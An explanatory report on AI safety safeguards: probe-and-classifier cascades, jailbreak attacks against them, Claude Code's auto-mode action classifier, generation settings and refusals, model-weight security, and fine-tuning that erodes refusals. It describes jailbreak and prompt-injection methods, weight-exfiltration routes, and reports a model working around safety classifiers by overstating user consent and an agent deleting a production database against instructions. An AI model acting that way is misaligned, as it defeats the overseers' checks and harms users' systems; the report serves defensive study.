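A cascade reduces the compute needed by running a small check on every conversation and a larger check only on those the first one flags. Suppose the small check uses 2% of the model's own compute and flags 10% of traffic, and the larger check uses 25%. The average is then 2% + 10% × 25% = 4.5%, compared with 25% for running the larger check on everything. The small check can have a fairly high false alarm rate, because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check and not to a refusal. But any harmful conversation it misses never reaches the larger check. If the small check flags 98% of harmful conversations and the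 larger one recognises 97% of those, the cascade stops about 95%.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, one about a third the size of the other. The smaller model read all the traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller model therefore used about 77% of the total compute, so the next saving had to come from that first stage.

### How the probe works

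The final system uses a probe as its first stage. For every token, the probe multiplies each activation by its own learned number, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−z). Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token.

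Training a probe is difficult because each label describes a whole conversation, while the probe must score an unfinished one. A harmful conversation may start harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give high scores to that start too. The researchers reduce this problem by giving the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. They also average scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm.

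On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers do. In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The final score for those conversations weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

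### What the 2026 figures are relative to

The researchers compared the production system with three others, including their own rebuild of the 2025 design. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets more than five of eight harmful questions answered, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute used for filtering (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
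|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The compute column covers only the filters. The widely quoted "40x" saving compares the production system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, the saving is about 29x. Anthropic says the production system adds roughly 1% to the model's own compute for traffic on Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

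The 0.05% refusal rate is a share of all production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. Anthropic measured it in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real conversations without acting on them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The rate is only about a third lower than the rebuilt design's, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

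The vulnerability rates rest on very few events. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the production system, and 13 in 695,000 against the rebuilt design. If the two systems were equally weak and every query had the same small chance of success, the production system would do this well about 15% of the time. Its testers had higher rewards and better preparation, which makes the result somewhat more impressive. None of them found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the earlier cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

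### Why most blocked conversations can be innocent

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a very low false refusal rate can block far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The filter stops 95 harmful conversations, misses five, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

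Fewer than 2% of the blocked conversations in this example are harmful, so a developer who banned an account after a single flag would nearly always ban an innocent person. With a false refusal rate of 0.38%, the filter would block about 38,000 harmless conversations to stop the same 95 harmful ones. The share of blocks that are correct also depends on who uses the service. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, about 16% of the original filter's blocks would be correct.

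Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two groups better, which usually requires clearer rules or better examples.

### Attacks and corrections later in 2026

Automated attacks soon got further than the human testers had. In February, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reported the first public automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Developing it took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, at a cost of $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI's, at a cost of $210. Those prices would deter hardly anyone, but a developer who watches for unusual activity might notice that many queries.

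In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges got past the deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Getting past a filter does not guarantee a useful answer, and 25 prompts is a small set. Still, this result makes it much less reassuring that earlier work found jailbreaks make a model less capable.

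Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5, its next major model, with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The filter had a wide safety margin, meaning that it also blocked requests that were very probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. The effect on scientific work was much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards.

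In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from outside experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier generally still triggers on harmful content but gives no figure for how much it catches, so it is unclear whether the change reduced protection.

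The next release, in September, shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable in that field. Even so, its filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

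### Fixed rules for agents

Fixed rules suit limits that people can state exactly. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, contrasts hard enforcement, in which ordinary software applies a rule the same way every time, with soft enforcement, in which a learned model judges each case. Hard enforcement can ban certain words or block access to a database. Hateful speech has no exact definition, so a developer who wants to prevent it has to use a learned classifier.

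Baracaldo warns against a third practice, in which the developer writes the rule into the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to make no changes. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete anything, the database software would have rejected the command whatever the model wrote.

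Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that such limits belong in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They say an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and that every action should pass through the harness, which should deny unknown actions by default. A sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks, limits the damage even if the agent does something nobody foresaw. They add that when a rule breaks, the failure is visible and developers can fix it quickly, whereas flaws in a model's training can go unnoticed.

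That advantage depends on someone having written the right rule. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to £500. A persuasive email can't make the agent pay £5,000, because the payment software would reject the payment. But the agent can pay £490 to the wrong supplier, or pay the same £490 invoice ten times, without breaking the rule. A classifier that reads the clerk's instructions might notice that the payment doesn't match them, but it might also miss this, and a clever message could mislead it.

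People also loosen rules that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let practically any program run.

### Classifiers that judge an agent's actions

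Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users soon stopped reading the requests and approved 97% of them, according to August 2026 figures. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, combines fixed rules with a classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules first allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Everything else goes to a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about anything the first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the pages it has read. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approving an action, and keeps hidden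 instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

Anthropic measured both kinds of error on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases where an agent went further than its user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

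| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had flagged. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

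A careful person would probably do better than auto mode, but people who click through dozens of requests seem to do much worse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. After 50 or more earlier requests, the testers stopped only about 5%. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

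Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the filter could prevent few additional attacks. The benefit of this kind of check is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's own automatic review reduced the success rate from 19% to about 6%.

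Auto mode can do much worse on cases chosen to be difficult. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were file edits that the fixed rules had approved before the classifier could examine them. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the test does reveal a design weakness. An edit inside a project folder is normally easy to undo, but the edited file may control a live system.

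Agents sometimes bypass these checks. In its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. According to the system card, these were less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

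## Settings that control how text is generated

Generation settings affect how software picks each token of a reply, a step between the service's input and output filters. Training leaves a small probability of a harmful reply, and these settings affect how often one appears. On their own services, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have recently stopped letting customers change several of these settings.

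### From scores to a chosen token

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any positive or negative number. Software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

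Only the gaps between scores matter. Dividing the scores by a temperature (T) below 1 widens the gaps and favours the leading token, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software always picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that replies can still vary slightly at zero. One cause is rounding error, which can differ between runs because a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order. Even a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores.

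Greedy decoding would make a model's behaviour easier to predict, but *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier findings that text produced at low temperatures can be bland or repetitive, and that higher temperatures add variety but reduce coherence. Google Cloud recommends starting at a temperature of 1.0 and raising it if replies are too generic or too short.

### Settings that limit the choice of tokens

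Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 1 is greedy decoding. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B but excludes C. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, written for older Gemini models, describes applying top-k first, then top-p, and then drawing a token at random from those that remain. Both settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero, which a temperature above zero cannot do.

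Token bias adds a fixed number to the score of a chosen token before softmax. A company could use a large negative bias to keep a swear word out of its chatbot's replies, though the model could still produce a synonym or spell the word with other tokens. Repetition penalties similarly lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

A fixed output format further restricts which tokens the model can choose. If the reply must be "yes" or "no", the software can exclude every token that would lead to anything else. This makes some harmful outputs impossible, since a tool that can output only one of five department names cannot write a threatening letter. A badly designed format can also exclude the safe answer. For instance, a form that accepts only a number rules out the reply "I don't know".

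Maximum output length stops a reply after a set number of tokens. According to Google Cloud, 100 tokens is roughly 60 to 80 words. The limit controls cost and prevents endless replies, but it is a weak safeguard because a user can ask for the rest in the next message. It can also cut off a warning at the end of the reply.

### A worked example with two options

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and can either refuse, which has a score of 4, or comply, which has a score of 2. At temperature 1, the probability of compliance is e² / (e⁴ + e²), or about 0.12. The table adds two other temperatures and the chance of at least one compliance in ten independent draws.

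| Temperature | Compliance in one draw | At least one compliance in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

The model's weights and scores are the same in every row, but a tester who tries once at temperature 0.5 would almost certainly see a refusal, while a customer who tries ten times at temperature 2 would almost certainly get at least one harmful reply.

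Top-p also changes the result. At temperature 1, refusal has a probability of 0.88, so a top-p of 0.85 removes compliance. At temperature 2, the probability of refusal falls to 0.73, so the same top-p keeps both options.

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring reply more likely, whether or not that reply is safe, so a low temperature is not always safer. If a jailbreak reversed the scores, so that compliance had 4 and refusal 2, the model would comply 98% of the time at temperature 0.5 but only 73% at temperature 2.

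A real model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. If 100,000 senseless tokens each had a score of −10, they would together receive about 7% of the probability at temperature 1 but about 99% at temperature 2. Very high temperatures therefore tend to produce gibberish before competent harmful advice, unless top-k or top-p removes the senseless tokens.

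The example also treats the reply as one choice, but a model makes hundreds of choices as it writes. It may begin by agreeing and then decline, or decline and then give the information anyway. Many different first words can lead to a refusal, and a reasoning model generates a chain of thought before it starts the reply. Filters may also stop a harmful reply after the model has written it. Even so, the result of a safety test still depends on the settings, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

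### Tests at different settings

In 2023, researchers at Princeton University varied only the generation settings and the use of a system prompt on 11 open-weight models, now several generations old, and got harmful replies to more than 95% of their test requests. Only two of the models had explicit safety training, and one of those went from almost no harmful replies under its default settings to 95%. Human reviewers judged that somewhat more than half of the replies counted as harmful contained harmful instructions, so the overall rate overstates the practical danger. The models' developers had generally tested them only under default settings.

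Later work suggests a smaller but persistent effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, across repeated runs at the same temperature, models refused in some runs and complied in others for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These figures are not directly comparable with the Princeton rate, which counted a request as answered if any of many settings produced a harmful reply. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, since one of the two models that judged the replies ran at temperature 1. The study did not test models with 70 billion or more weights, so it provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

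Safety benchmarks usually take one reply per request. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1, so the paper recommends at least three replies per request. Three may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but that is too few to find rare failures. In the worked example at temperature 1, three replies would include a compliant one only 32% of the time, and a tester would need 24 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one.

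*Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a way to keep the variety of high temperatures without the extra harmful replies. The software first generates the beginning of a greedy reply. If that beginning is a refusal, the user receives the greedy refusal. Otherwise the software discards it and starts again at the high temperature. In the worked example, the greedy choice is to refuse, so the user would get a refusal on every attempt.

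The method makes refusals consistent without making them more accurate. A jailbreak still works if it raises the score for compliance above the score for refusal. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, it will refuse it every time, whereas with ordinary sampling it might sometimes have answered. The method also works only if the person running the model leaves it on.

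### What displayed probabilities reveal

Some services can return the probability of each token along with the text, usually as a logarithm. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting that does this for every token the model chose. Customers can use these probabilities to spot uncertain answers. For example, a program that sorts letters into complaints and enquiries could pass a letter to a person to check when the model gives its chosen label a probability of only 55%.

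An outsider can learn much more about the model from the same figures than from the words. Someone who sees only replies would need about 1,000 of them to estimate a probability of 0.12 to within a percentage point, but a service that displays probabilities gives the answer in one request. This helps a rival train a copy by distillation, because the copy can learn how the original ranks all the alternatives, not just which one it chose. It also helps someone searching for a jailbreak, because they can see when a change of wording makes refusal slightly less likely, even if the model still refuses.

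An outsider can also use probabilities to learn something about the weights. The difference between the logarithms of two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. In the worked example, ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2, which is the difference between the scores of 4 and 2. The network calculates all its scores from one list of activations, typically a few thousand numbers, using fixed weights in the last layer, so the scores of 100,000 tokens cannot vary independently. With enough complete lists of scores, an outsider can work out how many activations there are and learn a good deal about the last layer, which is a small part of a large model. A service can make this harder by rounding the probabilities or returning only the top few.

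### What customers can change

As of late 2026, the three companies document similar restrictions but enforce them differently. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so their customers cannot change these settings. The rule does not apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when they run without reasoning. The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's general reference says that support for settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

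Google has deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards. These two models ignore any value a customer sends, so old programs keep running. Google says that later generations will return an error instead. The notice applies to all future Gemini releases, which should include Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October. Repetition penalties already cause an error on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

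On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error if a customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same restriction for those models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers who use the model through Amazon must leave temperature at 1.0 or unset and top-p at 0.99 or unset, may not specify both, and cannot use top-k. Some older models are more flexible, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* indicate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

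| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Customers must leave them out | The service ignores them | The service accepts only the default |
| Amount of reasoning | Five levels, with no way to turn it off | Adjustable, medium by default | Five levels, with no way to turn it off |
| Fixed output formats | Available | Available | Available |
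| Maximum output in tokens | 128,000 | About 64,000 | 128,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five reasoning levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and Anthropic uses the same names. This setting has partly replaced temperature as the customer's main control, and a test result at one level may not hold at another. Anthropic reports, for example, that at low effort Claude Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to answer from memory instead of calling a search tool. A developer who checked the accuracy of a medical information service at high effort would need to check it again before switching to low.

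Anthropic and Google have also stopped letting customers write the beginning of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Programmers often used it for harmless purposes, such as making a reply start in the right format, and both companies now recommend written instructions or fixed output formats instead. The restriction plausibly helps safety too, because whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its reply.

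### Stated reasons and inference

OpenAI's and Google's guides give no reason for removing the temperature setting, and Anthropic's migration guide presents the limit only as a compatibility rule. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent replies put explicit rules in the system instruction instead. This is a weaker control for anyone who relied on temperature 0, because the model may not follow the instruction and the service still draws tokens at random. Baracaldo criticises a similar practice as "Pretty Please" enforcement.

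OpenAI, at least, most likely restricts these settings for technical reasons, since its restriction applies exactly when reasoning is on. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, and one badly chosen token early on can lead to errors in the rest. A company that has trained and tuned a model at one temperature therefore has good reason to run it at that temperature. Hiding token probabilities also makes the model harder to copy, which would give OpenAI a commercial motive, but its guide does not mention one.

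Watermarking may partly explain why Anthropic prevents customers from changing temperature, top-p and top-k on some models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how a secret key and the preceding few words replace the usual random number generator when Claude picks between equally suitable words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the pattern. The method depends on random choices, which greedy decoding does not make. In November, Anthropic warned that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if a customer had changed any of these settings. It gave no such warning for Claude Opus 4.7, which does not allow those changes. However, the limits on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 seem to predate the watermark's announcement in August 2026, and Anthropic has not linked the two.

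Fixed settings make safety tests more relevant because a company that allows only one temperature can test the model under the conditions every customer will use, without checking hundreds of combinations. But if the temperature is fixed at 1, as Anthropic does, the output is still unpredictable. Outside testers can't set the temperature to 0, which would make a failure easier to reproduce, so they have to rely on repeated sampling.

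### Why the limits don't extend to downloaded weights

A provider can enforce these limits because every request passes through its own software or that of a partner such as AWS. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs the software that generates the text on their own machine. The developer can supply a file with recommended settings, but the user can edit it or replace the few lines of code that apply the temperature. The developer could also build a lower temperature into the model by doubling all the weights in the last layer, which would double the scores and have the same effect as halving the temperature. But the user could cancel this by setting the temperature to 2.

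A developer who plans to release weights can still train the model to refuse harmful requests under many different generation settings. When the Princeton researchers tried this on one of the two safety-trained models, the share of harmful requests that their method got answered fell from 95% to 69%. That is a real improvement, but the model still answered most of the requests, and a user who has the weights can also undo the training.

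## Control of the model's weights

Filters and fixed generation settings work only while the developer or a partner runs the model. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without these safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers who do not publish their weights therefore restrict who can copy or change them.

### What a copy of the weights makes possible

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024) and based partly on interviews with 32 experts, explains why the weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, the cost of which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture (the plan of how the network's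 parts connect), but may be able to work it out from the weights. The largest models need many expensive chips, so a stolen copy is more useful to a rival company or a government than to a lone hacker.

Google DeepMind (2025) gives as one reason for its security measures that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". Data filtering like that tested in *Deep Ignorance* is a partial exception, because a stolen copy of the model also lacks the information that was filtered out.

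A developer cannot withdraw or update a copy of the weights that someone else holds. RAND cites press reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and considers at least one of them among the best of its day.

The weights are also easier to protect than many other secrets, such as the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise and many employees need to know. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full, since most work only requires sending the model inputs and receiving outputs.

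### Four forms of access

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | Send requests and read replies | Weights, filters, settings, logs and accounts |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Also change a private copy of the model with their own examples | The same, but the model's trained behaviour may change |
| Access for vetted users | Use a version with fewer restrictions | Usually the weights and the accounts, with looser filters |
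| Full download | Run, alter and share the model | Nothing technical, only the terms of a licence |

In the first three forms, the developer can close the account of a user who causes trouble. Vetted access usually works through a service, as with Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can also send the weights to selected users under contract, but then depends on every recipient to keep them safe. Meta's model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers.

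People can also gain unauthorized access to an unfiltered model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's programming interface. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. Closing the account would not have ended the contractors' access to the model if they had copied the weights.

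### Restricting who can reach the weights

RAND's first recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. Those who still have access should work through a narrow software interface. For example, a researcher might be able to test the model but have no command for copying the weights.

RAND recommends that more than one person approve riskier operations. For example, if an engineer asked to move the weights to another data centre, the software would hold the request until a colleague had checked it and approved it with a separate security key. If one employee in 500 were willing to steal the model, and the approver were a random colleague, both people would be willing to steal it in only about one pair in 250,000.

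In practice, the protection is weaker than this. Thieves can choose their accomplices, and a hacker who controls both employees' computers needs neither person's consent. An approver may stop reading the requests, like the Claude Code users who approved 97% of theirs. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, emergency permissions that let certain staff, for instance in legal or operations teams, bypass several layers of security at once.

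### Protected hardware

Developers can encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model. An attacker who controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard written with input from security staff at leading AI companies, describes a strict version. Each AI chip has a secret key built in at the factory, which it uses to prove its identity and show what code it is running. The chip receives encrypted weights, blocks the host computer from its memory, and only then decrypts them. Before restoring the host's access, it encrypts anything that has to leave. Even an administrator with full control of the host would see only encrypted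 data.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection depends on the host's main processor, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining several permitted operations. New security features take years to develop, so the draft urges AI companies to approach chip makers while they are still designing the chips.

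### Limiting how fast data can leave

A slow connection can protect a very large file even if the attacker has already broken in. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, but about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. The attacker can shorten the copying time by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces the file to a quarter of its size, but usually lowers the model's quality.

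| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte | Same model compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft, but it helps little if nobody is watching for one. It has to apply to all outgoing connections combined and be built into the hardware, since an attacker who has taken over the computers could switch off a software limit. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the building also needs guards and searches.

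A popular service needs a connection faster than 1 megabit per second. If a token takes about four bytes, that speed can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second each. A service generating 100,000 replies at once would need 160 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy out a terabyte of weights in 14 hours.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. To stay below the limit, staff could summarise results inside the enclave or remove the model's chain of thought before sending out a reply. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, a problem the draft does not resolve.

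A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in what look like normal replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing replies are what the model would have produced. The aim is to increase the time needed to steal the weights this way from minutes or hours to days or years.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. The table's examples for level 5 come from Thiergart and colleagues' draft.

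| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Individual permissions, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
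| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | No connection to outside networks, weight enclaves |

The higher levels differ so much from the lower ones partly because of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. RAND notes that monitoring software and a modest number of layers of defense can work against an attacker who has two zero-days. An attacker with 50 may get past every layer. Thiergart and colleagues describe the level 5 attacker as an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

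RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against such an attacker, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. The level 5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no public access, so a developer could not run a public chatbot from a network that follows it. The draft is meant mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, whose most valuable models may be used internally.

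### What the leading developers meet

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as telling the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen also acknowledged that better protection, such as isolating systems and restricting employees' access, could slow the companies' work.

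Anthropic disputes how the report described the assessments and says RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). However, in its August risk report, the company said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine new zero-days, and that no leading developer met that standard. This admission is stronger evidence than the exact RAND level, because the levels are rough benchmarks rather than pass-or-fail certifications.

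*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, explains that Google now recommends "Security Level 2+" for models whose dangerous capabilities could be misused. This is RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. However, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept weaker security if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer did this, none would have to improve its security.

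Some preparation for the higher levels has begun. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are also recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

### How fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a service can damage its safety training, even by accident, without having access to the weights. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a chatbot on 5,000 polite, useful answers about hotels and flights. None of the examples contains a refusal, so the training makes the model more likely to answer directly. The model uses many of the same weights for hotel questions and harmful requests, so it can also become more likely to answer the harmful requests, and nothing in the new training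 rewards it for refusing them.

A small change in scores can have a large effect on how often a model refuses. In the earlier two-option example, refusal had a score of 4 and compliance a score of 2, so the model complied 12% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal score by one point and raises the compliance score by one, the model complies half the time. The original safety training often included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but a customer's fine-tuning may not include one.

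Experiments have shown that a little training can undo a safeguard. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, training on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Both results concern methods that suppress knowledge or disrupt its use, so they do not show how quickly training would remove a model's ordinary refusals.

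### Screening the data and testing the result

A provider can run a classifier over a customer's examples before training and reject those that contain harmful requests and answers. This should catch a customer who openly trains the model to help with crime. It won't catch the travel company, whose examples are all harmless, and it may miss a customer who spreads a harmful lesson over many innocent-looking examples. In the *Terminator* experiment described earlier, the training data contained only benevolent goals, but the model still learned hidden murderous behavior.

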